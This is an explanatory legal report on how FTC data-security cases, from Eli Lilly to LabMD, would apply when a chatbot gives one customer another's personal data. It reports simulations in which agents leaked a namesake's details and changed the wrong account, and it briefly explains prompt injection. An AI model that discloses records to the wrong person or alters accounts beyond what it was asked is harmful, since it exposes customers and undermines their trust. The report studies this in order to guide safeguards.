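# What counts as reasonable security when a language model discloses personal data

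## How a language model gives out personal data, and the two legal duties this raises

Reasonable security is the legal duty to protect personal data with precautions proportionate to the risk, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of protection. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person. In the United States, the standard comes largely from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that has developed it case by case under a 1914 mandate. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, reviewed 47 of the agency's cybersecurity actions from 2002 to 2024 and found that together they form a body of "reasonable" practices. Most such actions end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a court ruling on the merits. A separate duty, breach notification, requires a company to tell regulators or the people concerned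 after personal data gets out.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give out personal data in ordinary conversation, even if the user asked for something else entirely. A conversational disclosure occurs when a model's reply includes personal data that the recipient is not entitled to. Rules that lawmakers and regulators developed with hackers in mind are awkward to apply to such disclosures, partly because of how a model produces its replies.

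### How personal data gets into a reply

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a guide for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts that doesn't represent the board's official position, describes the process. Software first splits the user's message into tokens and turns each one into numbers. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a likely next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

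A language model calculates each token from its parameters, which training fixed in advance, and the text in front of it at that moment. It produces a customer's home address the same way it produces a recipe, and no step checks whether the reader is entitled to the next token. Training can make a refusal the more likely output in some situations, but that is weaker protection than a control that blocks disclosure. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) says that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people, which is the standard most people would set. The paper argues that the models of 2022 couldn't judge context well enough to meet it.

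Personal data can reach a reply from three places, and the one researchers know best is the training data. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and a model can retain passages in a form that it can reproduce, which is called memorisation. Experimenters have extracted memorised names, addresses and phone numbers. Researchers disagree about how much memorisation matters in practice. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call the danger from the initial, web-scale training overrated, especially for passages that occur fewer than four times in the data. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular material, such as a company's customer emails, because the model passes over a small set of documents several times.

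A chat service can also disclose personal data by showing one user another user's conversation. This happens when the ordinary software around the model fails to match a stored conversation to the right account. The model plays no part in this. Mireshghallah and Li's table of incidents lists the leak of stored chats as "Model not directly involved", and an engineer would treat a session mix-up like any other website bug.

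The last source of personal data is the files and tools that a company connects to the model. Barberá gives the example of a firm that sells kitchen equipment and wants a chatbot that recognises its customers. The customer logs in and types a question. If the question needs background, the software searches the customer database and the firm's documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, and the model uses that to write its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. In other systems, called agents, the model issues the search itself and can change records as well as read them. In both kinds of system, the model can disclose personal data without having memorised it. If the prompt includes the wrong record, the model will probably give a fluent and accurate answer about the wrong person. An outsider can exploit the same connections through prompt injection, which is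 text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction, but the mistake can also happen without any outsider.

Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training data or with the protection of stored chats, while 2% dealt with leakage through agents and the material they retrieve. A legal standard based on what competent engineers already do has less established practice to draw on for that kind of leakage.

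### Who controls what

A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company that offers it to customers, staff or the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas a hotel chain with a chatbot is usually only a deployer. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". According to Barberá, a deployer can rent access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, adapt a finished model, or build its own from scratch.

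Different parties control the three sources of disclosure. Only the developer could have kept a phone number out of the original training data. Whoever runs the chat service is responsible for mix-ups between sessions. The deployer is responsible for the connected files, since it chose the databases and set the terms on which the assistant can read them. European data protection law similarly puts the main duties on the controller, the party that determines why and how to process the data. Barberá expects that to be the deployer in most cases. A developer that keeps the conversations for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller too.

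### The car-rental example

Suppose a car-rental company's website has an assistant that runs on a language model rented from a provider and is connected to the booking database. A customer asks about a booking, and the assistant replies with another customer's record.

In variant A, the record holds the other customer's name, address and rental dates. In variant B, it also holds a driver's licence number. Nobody attacked the system in either variant, and the customer asked the question in good faith.

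Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, produced nearly the same event in simulation. They took 87 customer-service tasks from tau-bench, a standard test in which an agent helps a simulated shopper, and gave each shopper a namesake with the same zip code. Thirteen agents ran the tasks, using a lookup tool that returns only the first matching customer. When the namesake came first in the database, the agents nearly always mistook that profile for the shopper's. In about 92% of these conversations, they repeated something from it that wasn't in the shopper's own records, such as an email address or an order number. In about a quarter, they changed the wrong account. When the shopper came first, the agents did neither. Two of the newest models available in October 2026 still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

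The 92% is the leak rate when two customers collide and the database holds them in the unlucky order. The experiment used only synthetic data and didn't measure how often real customers collide this way.

More usefully, Zhao and colleagues also tested remedies. When the tool returned every match, agents changed the wrong account much less often, but they read both profiles to tell them apart. Even when the shopper could supply a street address, agents leaked the namesake's data in nearly a third of conversations. Masking part of each address cut those leaks to less than a tenth of conversations, but the agent often named the namesake's street while asking the shopper to choose, doing so in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this was possible. The leaks stopped only when the tool required the shopper's street and released nothing until it matched a record. Agents then completed 66.5%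 of tasks, against 66.0% when no namesake existed. A street name is poor proof of identity, and Zhao and colleagues say that a real deployment also needs authentication.

The precaution that worked was therefore in the database query, outside the model. Instructions to the model do less. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of the time as business assistants by asking them directly for confidential material, including other customers' contact details and orders. Under a standard prompt, every model declined less than 3% of the time. When the prompt included explicit guidelines to decline such requests, the best model declined 63% of the time, which fell to 48% when the conversation ran over several turns. Those models are now obsolete, and the test counted refusals, so some of the other replies may have given nothing away. But Zhao and colleagues found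 a similar limit with later models. When the lookup hid any second matching record, a line of caution in the prompt gave agents no information about whether one existed, and it made them act less often by about the same amount whether there was one match or two.

### Security, notification and consent

A company can violate the duty to secure data without violating the duty to report a breach, or the reverse. A rental company that lets its assistant fetch any booking without checking who is asking may have unreasonable security from the first day, even if no record has yet reached the wrong person and there is nothing to report. A company with excellent precautions can still suffer a breach, and then break the law by failing to report it.

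The FTC alleges inadequate security and late notification separately. Inside Privacy's *FTC announces 10 year information security consent orders with Illuminate Education* summarises one such complaint against Illuminate, which held data on more than 10 million students. Hackers got in with the credentials of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had failed to take reasonable security measures and had misrepresented the measures it did take. It also alleged that the company was late in telling school districts about the breach, contrary to its commitments to them.

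Both failings can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In a May 2022 post, FTC staff wrote that the Act in some instances creates "a de facto breach disclosure requirement", because silence can make harm to the affected parties more likely. According to the passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC signals additional scrutiny for data breaches* (2022), this requirement applies "regardless of whether a breach notification law applies". This is a position in a blog post, not a rule, but a company can't safely assume that it may stay silent just because no notification statute covers the data.

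Often the law will require no notice. All 50 states have a breach notification law, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), but these laws typically protect a name only in combination with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number together with the code that opens the account. Some states add medical, biometric or other items. In this report, "listed data" means any of these items. The same software fault causes the disclosure in both variants of the rental example. Variant A contains no listed data, so under a typical statute the company would owe the other customer no notice, even though a stranger now knows where that customer lives and when the customer may be away. Variant B includes the licence number, which is listed data, but notice would still depend on whether answering a customer's query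 counts as the "unauthorized acquisition" in the usual definition of a breach.

European law also requires a legal ground, such as consent, for any use of personal data, so a disclosure can be unlawful even if the company's security is perfect. The company may have had no right to use the data at all, or no right to use it in that way. The other customer in the rental example gave an address to rent a car, and didn't agree to have it shown to a stranger in a chat window.

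Consent is even harder with training data. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then texts Charlie about it. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages, so Alice's consent or refusal doesn't settle what happens to the information. Deployers can't leave this entirely to the developer. According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a summary of a European Data Protection Board opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should look into whether the developer built it lawfully, although unlawful processing during development doesn't automatically make the deployment unlawful.

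### Security law without an intruder

Illuminate is a typical security case. An intruder got into the system with credentials that should have stopped working years before, and the missing precaution is easy to name.

The rental example has no such person. The company gave the assistant access to the bookings on purpose, and the customer was free to ask. A monitoring system that looks for strange log-ins or bulk downloads would record one routine query. The assistant's reply is also unlikely to contain a warning. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the agent made most of the changes to the wrong account without first sending a message that questioned whose account it was. The company may hear of the disclosure only if the customer who received the record reports it.

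Clerks make the same mistake when they open the wrong file and read it out over the phone, which is why call centres ask for a date of birth. But a clerk makes it once and may notice, while an assistant with a faulty lookup can repeat it for every pair of customers whose records it confuses.

This raises three legal questions. What must a company do to provide reasonable security when its assistant can read customer records? If the assistant gives a record to the wrong person, is that a breach the company must report? And can law made up mostly of settlements, a few court rulings and some reporting duties lead deployers to build safeguards like those that worked in the simulation?

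## The Federal Trade Commission's first data security cases, 2002 to 2006

Outside a few fields such as health care and finance, no U.S. federal statute specifies what reasonable security requires of a company. The FTC developed the standard from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which doesn't mention data. The section, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It covers most businesses but exempts a few, including banks and airlines. It therefore applies to the car-rental company with the assistant, but generally not to an airline with the same assistant.

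Between 2002 and 2006 the FTC applied those words to a drug maker, a clothing brand, a pet supplies chain, a warehouse club and a data broker. Two of the five cases involved no break-in.

### Deception and unfairness

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out what it must show to prove deception. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. The claim can be express or implied, and the FTC presumes that an express claim is material. In data security cases, the claim usually comes from a privacy policy, which the FTC compares with what the company did.

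The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no claim about it. Under a test that Congress wrote into Section 5 in 1994, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence but can't make it the main ground for finding a practice unfair. It also can't simply argue that a practice is bad for privacy without pointing to actual or likely injury.

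Under either theory, the FTC begins with a complaint, which it may issue once it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law. The company can then contest the complaint or settle. All five companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The complaints are still good evidence of the standard because they list the precautions the FTC thought each company should have taken.

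### A mistaken email becomes a security case

Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email service called Medi-messenger from March 2000 to June 2001. It sent subscribers reminders about their medication or anything else they chose. When Lilly closed the service, an employee wrote a new program to retrieve the subscribers' addresses and email them about the closure. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the message listed every address in its "To:" line, so all 669 subscribers could see who else had signed up.

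The daily reminders had come with that line blank. One subscriber told the ACLU, a civil liberties group, that the blank line had suggested Lilly would keep subscribers' identities confidential. An email address isn't listed data under a typical breach statute, but these addresses were sensitive because they were on Lilly's subscriber list.

The FTC alleged that the disclosure resulted from Lilly's missing internal measures, not just one employee's mistake. It said Lilly hadn't appropriately trained its employees in privacy and security. The employee who sent the email had no experience creating, testing or running the kind of program used to send it, and Lilly didn't provide appropriate oversight or help. Lilly also lacked adequate checks, such as a review of the program by experienced staff or an internal test before the email went out. A trial message to three colleagues would have revealed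 the fault. Some of these omissions also broke Lilly's own written policies.

The FTC accused Lilly of deception, although Lilly had told no specific lie. Lilly's privacy policies said that it respected visitors' privacy and had "security measures in place", including encryption of the connection to its websites. Neither statement was about bulk email, but the FTC read them as an implied claim that Lilly took steps "appropriate under the circumstances" to protect confidentiality, and alleged that this claim was false. On that reading, a company that offers a vague reassurance must take reasonable care, and an honest mistake can show that it didn't. The ACLU noted that the FTC had never before prosecuted an unintentional violation of a website's privacy policy.

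An order required Lilly to run a better security programme and review it every year. ClickZ's *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe* gives the order's length as 20 years. Lilly paid the FTC nothing for the email itself, though the ACLU planned to ask for a fine and damages for the subscribers. Section 5 gives the FTC few ways to fine a first offender. It provides civil penalties for breaking an FTC order, knowingly breaking an FTC rule, or knowingly doing something the FTC has already found unlawful in a contested case, and Lilly's email fell into none of these categories.

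### Foreseeable attacks: Guess and Petco

Guess, the clothing brand, and Petco, the pet supplies chain, both exposed credit card numbers through an attack called SQL injection. SQL, or Structured Query Language, is the language that many websites use to request records from a database. A carelessly written site builds each request by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a ready-made command. If the visitor types an order number, the database looks up that order. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs the fragment as part of the command, and a request for one customer's order can become a request for everybody's. The defence is to keep the visitor's text separate from the command, or to check it before it reaches the database. (Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between data and instructions, without so dependable a fix.)

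Guess's site had been open to such attacks since at least October 2000, according to the FTC, and in February 2002 a visitor used one to read card numbers in clear text. The site had promised that it stored all personal information "in an unreadable, encrypted format at all times", which the FTC said was false.

The FTC also challenged a broader claim by Guess, that it had measures in place to protect the information against loss, misuse and alteration. To call this claim false, the FTC had to say what adequate measures would have been, so a case about advertising claims brought a standard of care into the law. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003), Guess hadn't taken appropriate steps "to detect reasonably foreseeable vulnerabilities and prevent their exploitation".

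The FTC called the attack foreseeable because the industry already knew about it. The complaint against Guess, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (the DFRLab review), alleged that security experts had warned about such weaknesses since at least 1997 and that reports of successful attacks began in 2000. In announcing the settlement, the FTC also referred businesses to two public lists of the most critical vulnerabilities. The test is what a company could have learned from its industry, even if it never read the warnings.

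Petco settled in November 2004, 17 months after Guess, over the same kind of attack. Its website had told customers that "no one except you can access" the information they entered. The FTC alleged that Petco had failed to use "simple, readily available defenses" that would have blocked the attack. This allegation concerned the cost of protection as well as the foreseeability of the risk, because failing to fix a well-known vulnerability looks worse when the fix would have been cheap.

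The FTC's order required Guess to put someone in charge of its security programme, identify the risks to customer information, design and test safeguards against them, and adjust the programme whenever its business changed materially. The safeguards had to suit the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. An independent professional had to certify the programme within a year and every two years after that, and the order ran for 20 years.

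The order required Guess to consider internal as well as external risks, and it listed "unauthorized disclosure" first among the harms to guard against. If a company under a similar order connected an assistant to its customer records, it would have to assess the risk of the assistant giving a record to the wrong person.

### Unfairness without a broken promise

The case against BJ's Wholesale Club showed that promising customers less, as a cautious lawyer might have advised after Lilly, Guess and Petco, would not reliably protect a company from the FTC.

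BJ's ran about 150 members-only stores in the eastern United States. When a customer paid by card, the store's computers read the magnetic stripe and sent the details to the bank for approval. The same in-store network served the wireless scanners that BJ's used to track stock. The complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005), lists five failures:

- BJ's didn't encrypt card details, either in transit or while they sat on the store network.
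- It kept them in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user name and password.
- It didn't use readily available measures to limit wireless access to the network.
- It did too little to detect unauthorised access or to investigate its own security.
- It stored the details for up to 30 days when it had no business need for them, which also broke bank rules.

Starting in late 2003, banks found several million dollars in fraudulent purchases made with counterfeit copies of cards that customers had used at BJ's. Banks cancelled and reissued thousands of cards, and customers couldn't use their cards to access their credit or bank accounts while they waited for replacements. The FTC alleged that a hacker "could have" entered through the wireless network, but didn't allege that one did.

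The complaint alleges only unfairness, not deception, and quotes no privacy policy. BJ's had apparently made no representations to customers about security, according to CCB Journal's *Law Firms Effective Security Practices Now A National Requirement*. FTC chairman Deborah Majoras told a Senate panel that the agency had never before alleged that inadequate data security could be an unfair practice, as InternetNews' *Congress Reacts to Breach Onslaught* reported. From then on, a company could violate Section 5 through poor security even if it had made no promises about security.

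The facts easily met most of the unfairness test, because the losses were large and a shopper can't inspect a store's network before handing over a card. The FTC's complaint covers costs and benefits in only one sentence, which restates the statutory wording and doesn't estimate what the five precautions would have cost.

Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, was trying to work out how BJ's practices differed from industry standards. If they didn't, Goldman wrote, the case had significant implications for everyone who handles credit cards. Part of the answer is in the complaint, since bank rules already forbade BJ's to keep card details for so long, and few people would defend using a default password. But the FTC cited no outside rule for encryption or wireless access. It left open whether a company can be unreasonable while doing what its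 competitors do, which is a problem for language model deployers because common practice in their field is still forming.

### Selling records to impostors

ChoicePoint sold personal data to more than 50,000 subscribing businesses, including landlords, banks and private investigators. It held billions of records, which it gathered from courts, insurers, motor vehicle agencies and credit bureaus without contacting the people concerned, and those people couldn't have their records removed. To subscribe, a business sent an application with documents to show that it was legitimate, and ChoicePoint approved or rejected it.

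ChoicePoint approved some applicants who were impostors with false credentials. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) lists many warning signs that should have led ChoicePoint to reject them. ChoicePoint accepted a telephone bill at a residential rate as proof of a business address. It accepted articles of incorporation for businesses that were suspended or inactive, and tax papers that showed a registration cancelled a few days before the application. Some applicants left out a business licence number or even a last name. Supposedly separate businesses applied from the same fax number. ChoicePoint approved one application even though its internal reports linked the applicant to possible fraud.

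The FTC also faulted how ChoicePoint handled subscribers after approving them. One subscriber, supposedly an apartment leasing firm, bought far more consumer reports than it had apartments. Another kept its access even though its telephone was disconnected, its business address was wrong and its credit card was in a stranger's name. Law enforcement had been sending ChoicePoint subpoenas about fraudulent accounts since 2001.

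In February 2005 ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians, as state law required. It then notified about 111,000 people elsewhere and later another 17,000, for a total of 163,000. The impostors had received dates of birth, Social Security numbers and nearly 10,000 credit reports. At least 800 cases of identity theft followed. The episode later helped spread notification laws like California's.

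No one broke in to get the data in the ChoicePoint case, and a law-firm advisory, *ChoicePoint Latest FTC Data Security Case Produces the Largest Civil Penalty*, observed that there was no "breach" in the sense of stolen data. The FTC nevertheless alleged that the company had failed to use "reasonable and appropriate measures to secure" the information. The two measures it named were checking who subscribers were and monitoring what they did. Under this approach, security includes knowing who receives the data.

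The FTC alleged under Section 5 both that ChoicePoint's poor security was unfair and that its public claims were deceptive, including the claim that every customer had to pass "a rigorous credentialing process". It added two counts under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows companies that compile credit histories to release them only for certain purposes and requires them to make reasonable efforts to verify each new user.

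The FTC announced that ChoicePoint had agreed to pay $10 million in civil penalties, then the largest in the agency's history, and $5 million in consumer redress. The company also had to verify applicants' identities, visit some of their premises, audit how subscribers used the reports, and undergo outside security audits every other year until 2026. The FTC later acted against the company again over a breach of another database.

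ChoicePoint's $10 million penalty is a poor guide to what a chatbot's deployer might pay. The FTC sought it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allowed up to $2,500 for each violation, and a car-rental company that runs a chatbot doesn't normally compile credit reports. Without that statute, ChoicePoint would have faced a long order and no fine, much as Lilly did.

### Applying the cases to a chatbot

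Of the five cases, only the BJ's complaint describes a hacker getting into a company's network. In the other four, the data left through a channel that the company itself operated. Lilly's program emailed it, the databases behind the Guess and Petco shopping sites returned it on request, and ChoicePoint sold it. A chatbot's reply belongs with these four because it is also a channel that the company operates.

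ChoicePoint is the closest match for the car-rental assistant, because in both cases the company releases a record without properly checking who is asking. The remedy is also similar. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the leaks stopped when the lookup tool had to match the shopper's street to a record before releasing anything. But ChoicePoint's buyers were criminals, while the rental customer asked in good faith. Lilly is the better precedent for an accident. Nobody tricked Lilly and the recipients had done nothing wrong, yet the FTC still asked whether anyone had tested the program. A deployer that never tested its assistant on two customers with the same name could expect the same question.

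The DFRLab review includes only cases that involved a software vulnerability or an outside compromise and that rested on Section 5 alone. ChoicePoint does not meet the second condition. Lilly appears not to meet the first, since the earliest order in the review is one against Microsoft from 2002. A deployer that based its checklist on the review would find much about encryption and passwords but miss the two cases most like its own.

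None of the five cases fully matches the rental example, though, because none combines an innocent recipient, no promise of confidentiality and no financial loss. Lilly's recipients were innocent, but the FTC relied on the company's privacy policy. The FTC brought unfairness claims against BJ's and ChoicePoint, but criminals had already used the data.

The missing promise is probably the smaller problem. Most companies that take bookings online publish a privacy policy, and Lilly's case shows that a policy can say very little and still count as a promise. A line under the chat window warning that the assistant makes mistakes may not protect the company. According to the FTC's 1983 letter, pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. In the rental example, the customer whose address was disclosed may also never have opened the chat, and so may not have seen the warning.

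Injury is harder to establish. In variant A, one stranger learns another customer's name, address and rental dates, and perhaps nothing comes of it. According to Hartzog and Solove (2014), in *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*, the FTC holds that small harms can be substantial when they affect many people. Hartzog and Solove think that purely emotional harm belongs in private lawsuits. On this reasoning, the unfairness case is weak for a single misdirected record and stronger for a lookup that confuses every pair of namesakes in the database, particularly if the records hold licence numbers, as in variant B.

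A deployer might also argue that the risk was too new to foresee. Guess had about five years of public warnings before its attack, whereas research on assistants that retrieve the wrong customer's record is recent and limited. But this defence would be weak if the FTC described the failure as it described ChoicePoint's, as not checking who was asking, because that precaution is much older than chatbots.

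Even a close precedent has limited force, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Section 5 lets the FTC seek penalties from an outsider that knowingly repeats a practice the agency has already condemned, but only if it did so in a final order "other than a consent order", so a settlement with one company can't make another pay a penalty. Majoras nonetheless told the Senate panel that the BJ's settlement should give the business community "clear notice". The FTC has since used old complaints to help show that a risk was foreseeable. In 2022, according to the Atlantic Council review, it cited its 2018 complaint against Uber as a reason why Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, should have known that its practices were inadequate.

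Critics object that this amounts to making unwritten rules, so that companies learn what the law requires only when the FTC accuses them. Hartzog and Solove reply that any broad standard turns into something like rules when an agency applies it consistently, case by case, and that the FTC has mostly pursued egregious offenders and enforced widespread industry norms. They also concede that the FTC should explain its decisions better, for instance by publishing more and fuller letters when it closes an investigation without a complaint. Such letters would be especially useful to deployers, who can read what Lilly and ChoicePoint did wrong but have few examples of safeguards that the FTC examined and found good enough. Two companies, the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD, eventually refused to settle and challenged the FTC's authority.

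## Wyndham and LabMD: the courts test the reasonableness standard

Because every company in the FTC's early cases settled, no judge had ruled on whether poor data security could be an unfair practice. Wyndham, a hotel group, argued in a federal appeals court that it could not, and lost in 2015. LabMD, a medical laboratory, won in a different appeals court in 2018, but only because the FTC's order against it was too vague to enforce.

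### Three break-ins at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details on a computer system that connected to Wyndham's network in Phoenix, Arizona. The FTC alleged three intrusions, as summarised in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

In April 2008 hackers broke into one Phoenix hotel's local network, then guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers again got in through an administrator's account and took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham didn't notice for two months, until guests complained of fraudulent charges. Wyndham then found malware from the first attack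 on the systems of more than 30 hotels. In late 2009 hackers took the card details of another 69,000 people from 28 hotels, and a credit card company told Wyndham about the breach. The FTC put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more.

The FTC sued in 2012 and alleged seven failures:

- Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text.
- It allowed easily guessed passwords. At one hotel, the user name and password for a system from a company called Micros were both "micros".
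- It didn't use firewalls to separate the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet.
- It connected hotels to its network without making sure that they were secure. One ran an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update.
- It didn't adequately restrict outside vendors' access.
- It did too little to detect intruders or investigate its security.
- It responded poorly to incidents and didn't check its network for the malware from the earlier attack.

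Because Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim before trial, the judges took these allegations as true. The company argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business. The court knew of no authority for this and said that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when someone else inflicts it. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

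The car-rental company couldn't even make the argument about criminals, since its own assistant hands over the record.

### Fair notice

Wyndham also argued that the FTC had never told companies which security practices the law required. The government can't constitutionally punish someone under a law that fails to give fair notice of what it prohibits, and Wyndham said this entitled it to know the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty".

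The court held that Wyndham had argued itself out of that standard. Judges demand such certainty when they defer to an agency's reading of a law, because the agency may choose a stricter reading than a judge would. But Wyndham didn't want the court to defer to the FTC. By the court's count, it had said on seven occasions that the FTC had no reading that deserved deference. In that case the judges would interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. (In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so a company that challenged the FTC today would probably get the same answer.)

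The fair notice requirement is easy to meet for a civil law that regulates business. The court found enough guidance in the unfairness test that Congress wrote in 1994, which it read as calling for a cost-benefit analysis. A company must weigh the likelihood and size of harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, at a given level of security, against what stronger security would cost consumers. The court admitted that some cases would be borderline, but said companies aren't entitled to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls".

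On the facts alleged, Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption for certain files, not merely of using weak ones. The court said that after the second break-in, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a judge might find its security inadequate. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security actually failed the test, and no court ever did, because Wyndham settled later that year.

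### The cost-benefit test on the car-rental example

Suppose the rental company is deciding whether it needs another safeguard. All the figures are invented. The assistant handles 2,000,000 conversations a year and discloses another customer's record in one of every 100,000, or 20 times a year. Each disclosure causes $2,000 of harm on average.

Expected harm = 20 × $2,000 = $40,000 a year

A control that costs $30,000 a year and stops 90% of the wrong disclosures would prevent $36,000 of harm. It passes the test because its benefit exceeds its cost, and the company would have trouble justifying not having it. A control that costs $150,000 a year fails, because even a perfect one could prevent only $40,000 of harm. Once the company has the $30,000 control, only $4,000 of expected harm remains, so any second control would have to cost less than that to pass.

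Small changes to the inputs reverse these results. If each disclosure does $500 of harm, the $30,000 control prevents only $9,000 of harm and is not worth its cost. If the assistant makes the mistake once in 20,000 conversations, the expected harm is $200,000. The $150,000 control would then be worth its cost if it stopped 90% of disclosures and no cheaper control did the same.

The company probably doesn't know which of these situations it's in, because it relies on recipients to report wrong disclosures. If it received 20 reports last year and one recipient in five reports, there were actually 100 wrong disclosures, which is the one-in-20,000 rate. The company can't get the real rate from the simulation by Zhao and colleagues either.

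Harm is even harder to price. Nineteen of the 20 disclosures might do no harm, while the twentieth reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner. If that one disclosure does $40,000 of harm, the average is still $2,000, but few people would consider this equivalent to 20 disclosures that each do $2,000 of harm. In a passage quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses the Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's Authority to Regulate Cybersecurity* (2015), the FTC says it considers the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of available tools, but it doesn't say how much each factor counts.

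Costs and benefits are much easier to weigh when a control is cheap. If something like the simulation's street check cost the rental company $3,000 a year and stopped 90% of its 20 disclosures, its benefit would exceed its cost as long as each disclosure did more than about $167 of harm. A company that left out such a control would struggle to defend itself, even if the figures were very uncertain.

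### LabMD and the shared file

LabMD tested medical samples for cancer. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. LimeWire could share any folder, and the billing manager had set it to share "My Documents". According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), between July 2007 and May 2008 that folder held a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers, dates of birth and codes for laboratory tests. Two to five million people were logged in to the file-sharing network at any given time.

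Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and then tried to sell LabMD its services. It falsely claimed that other people were searching for and downloading the file. LabMD turned Tiversa down, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

This is closer to a chatbot's disclosure than Wyndham is, in that nobody had to break in. LabMD's own computer was sharing the file with anyone who looked for it. The only known recipients were Tiversa, the FTC and a Dartmouth professor who studied the file and didn't pass it on. The FTC therefore had to show that patients suffered substantial injury, or were likely to, without evidence that anyone had misused their data.

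The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge, who tries cases within the agency, dismissed it because the FTC hadn't proved actual or likely injury. The FTC's staff appealed to the commissioners, who had issued the complaint, and in July 2016 the commissioners reversed the judge. They found that the disclosure was itself a privacy harm, even if an intangible one, and that exposing the file on LimeWire was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a comprehensive security programme. The order would last until at least 2036.

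In variant A of the rental example, the FTC would have no unfairness case under the judge's approach without evidence that the stranger was likely to do something harmful. Under the commissioners' approach, the disclosure alone could be enough, although an address and some rental dates are less sensitive than medical tests.

The courts haven't settled the question. In 2023, as the Atlantic Council recounts, a judge rejected the FTC's case against Kochava, which sells location data, because the agency hadn't shown how the company's practices could cause substantial injury. The judge let the case go ahead in February 2024, after the FTC explained in more detail what might happen to the people whose data Kochava sold.

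### Why the court struck down the order

The appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order didn't prohibit any particular conduct. It required a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to LabMD's size and the sensitivity of its data. The FTC had used much the same wording since 2002. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, and didn't decide whether its patients had suffered an injury.

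To explain the problem, the court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, X, and so isn't reasonably designed. Experts for the two sides disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs X. The order doesn't mention X, so the judge has no way to choose between them, and the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge orders X anyway, the FTC can return later to demand Y and then Z, until the judge is in effect running the company. A company that broke the order could face a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day, so the court thought the company must be able to tell what the order required.

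The court suggested that a narrower order could have worked, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. By the same logic, an order requiring the rental company to operate its assistant "reasonably" would be open to challenge, but one barring the lookup tool from releasing a booking until the customer enters a code sent to the phone number on file would probably be specific enough.

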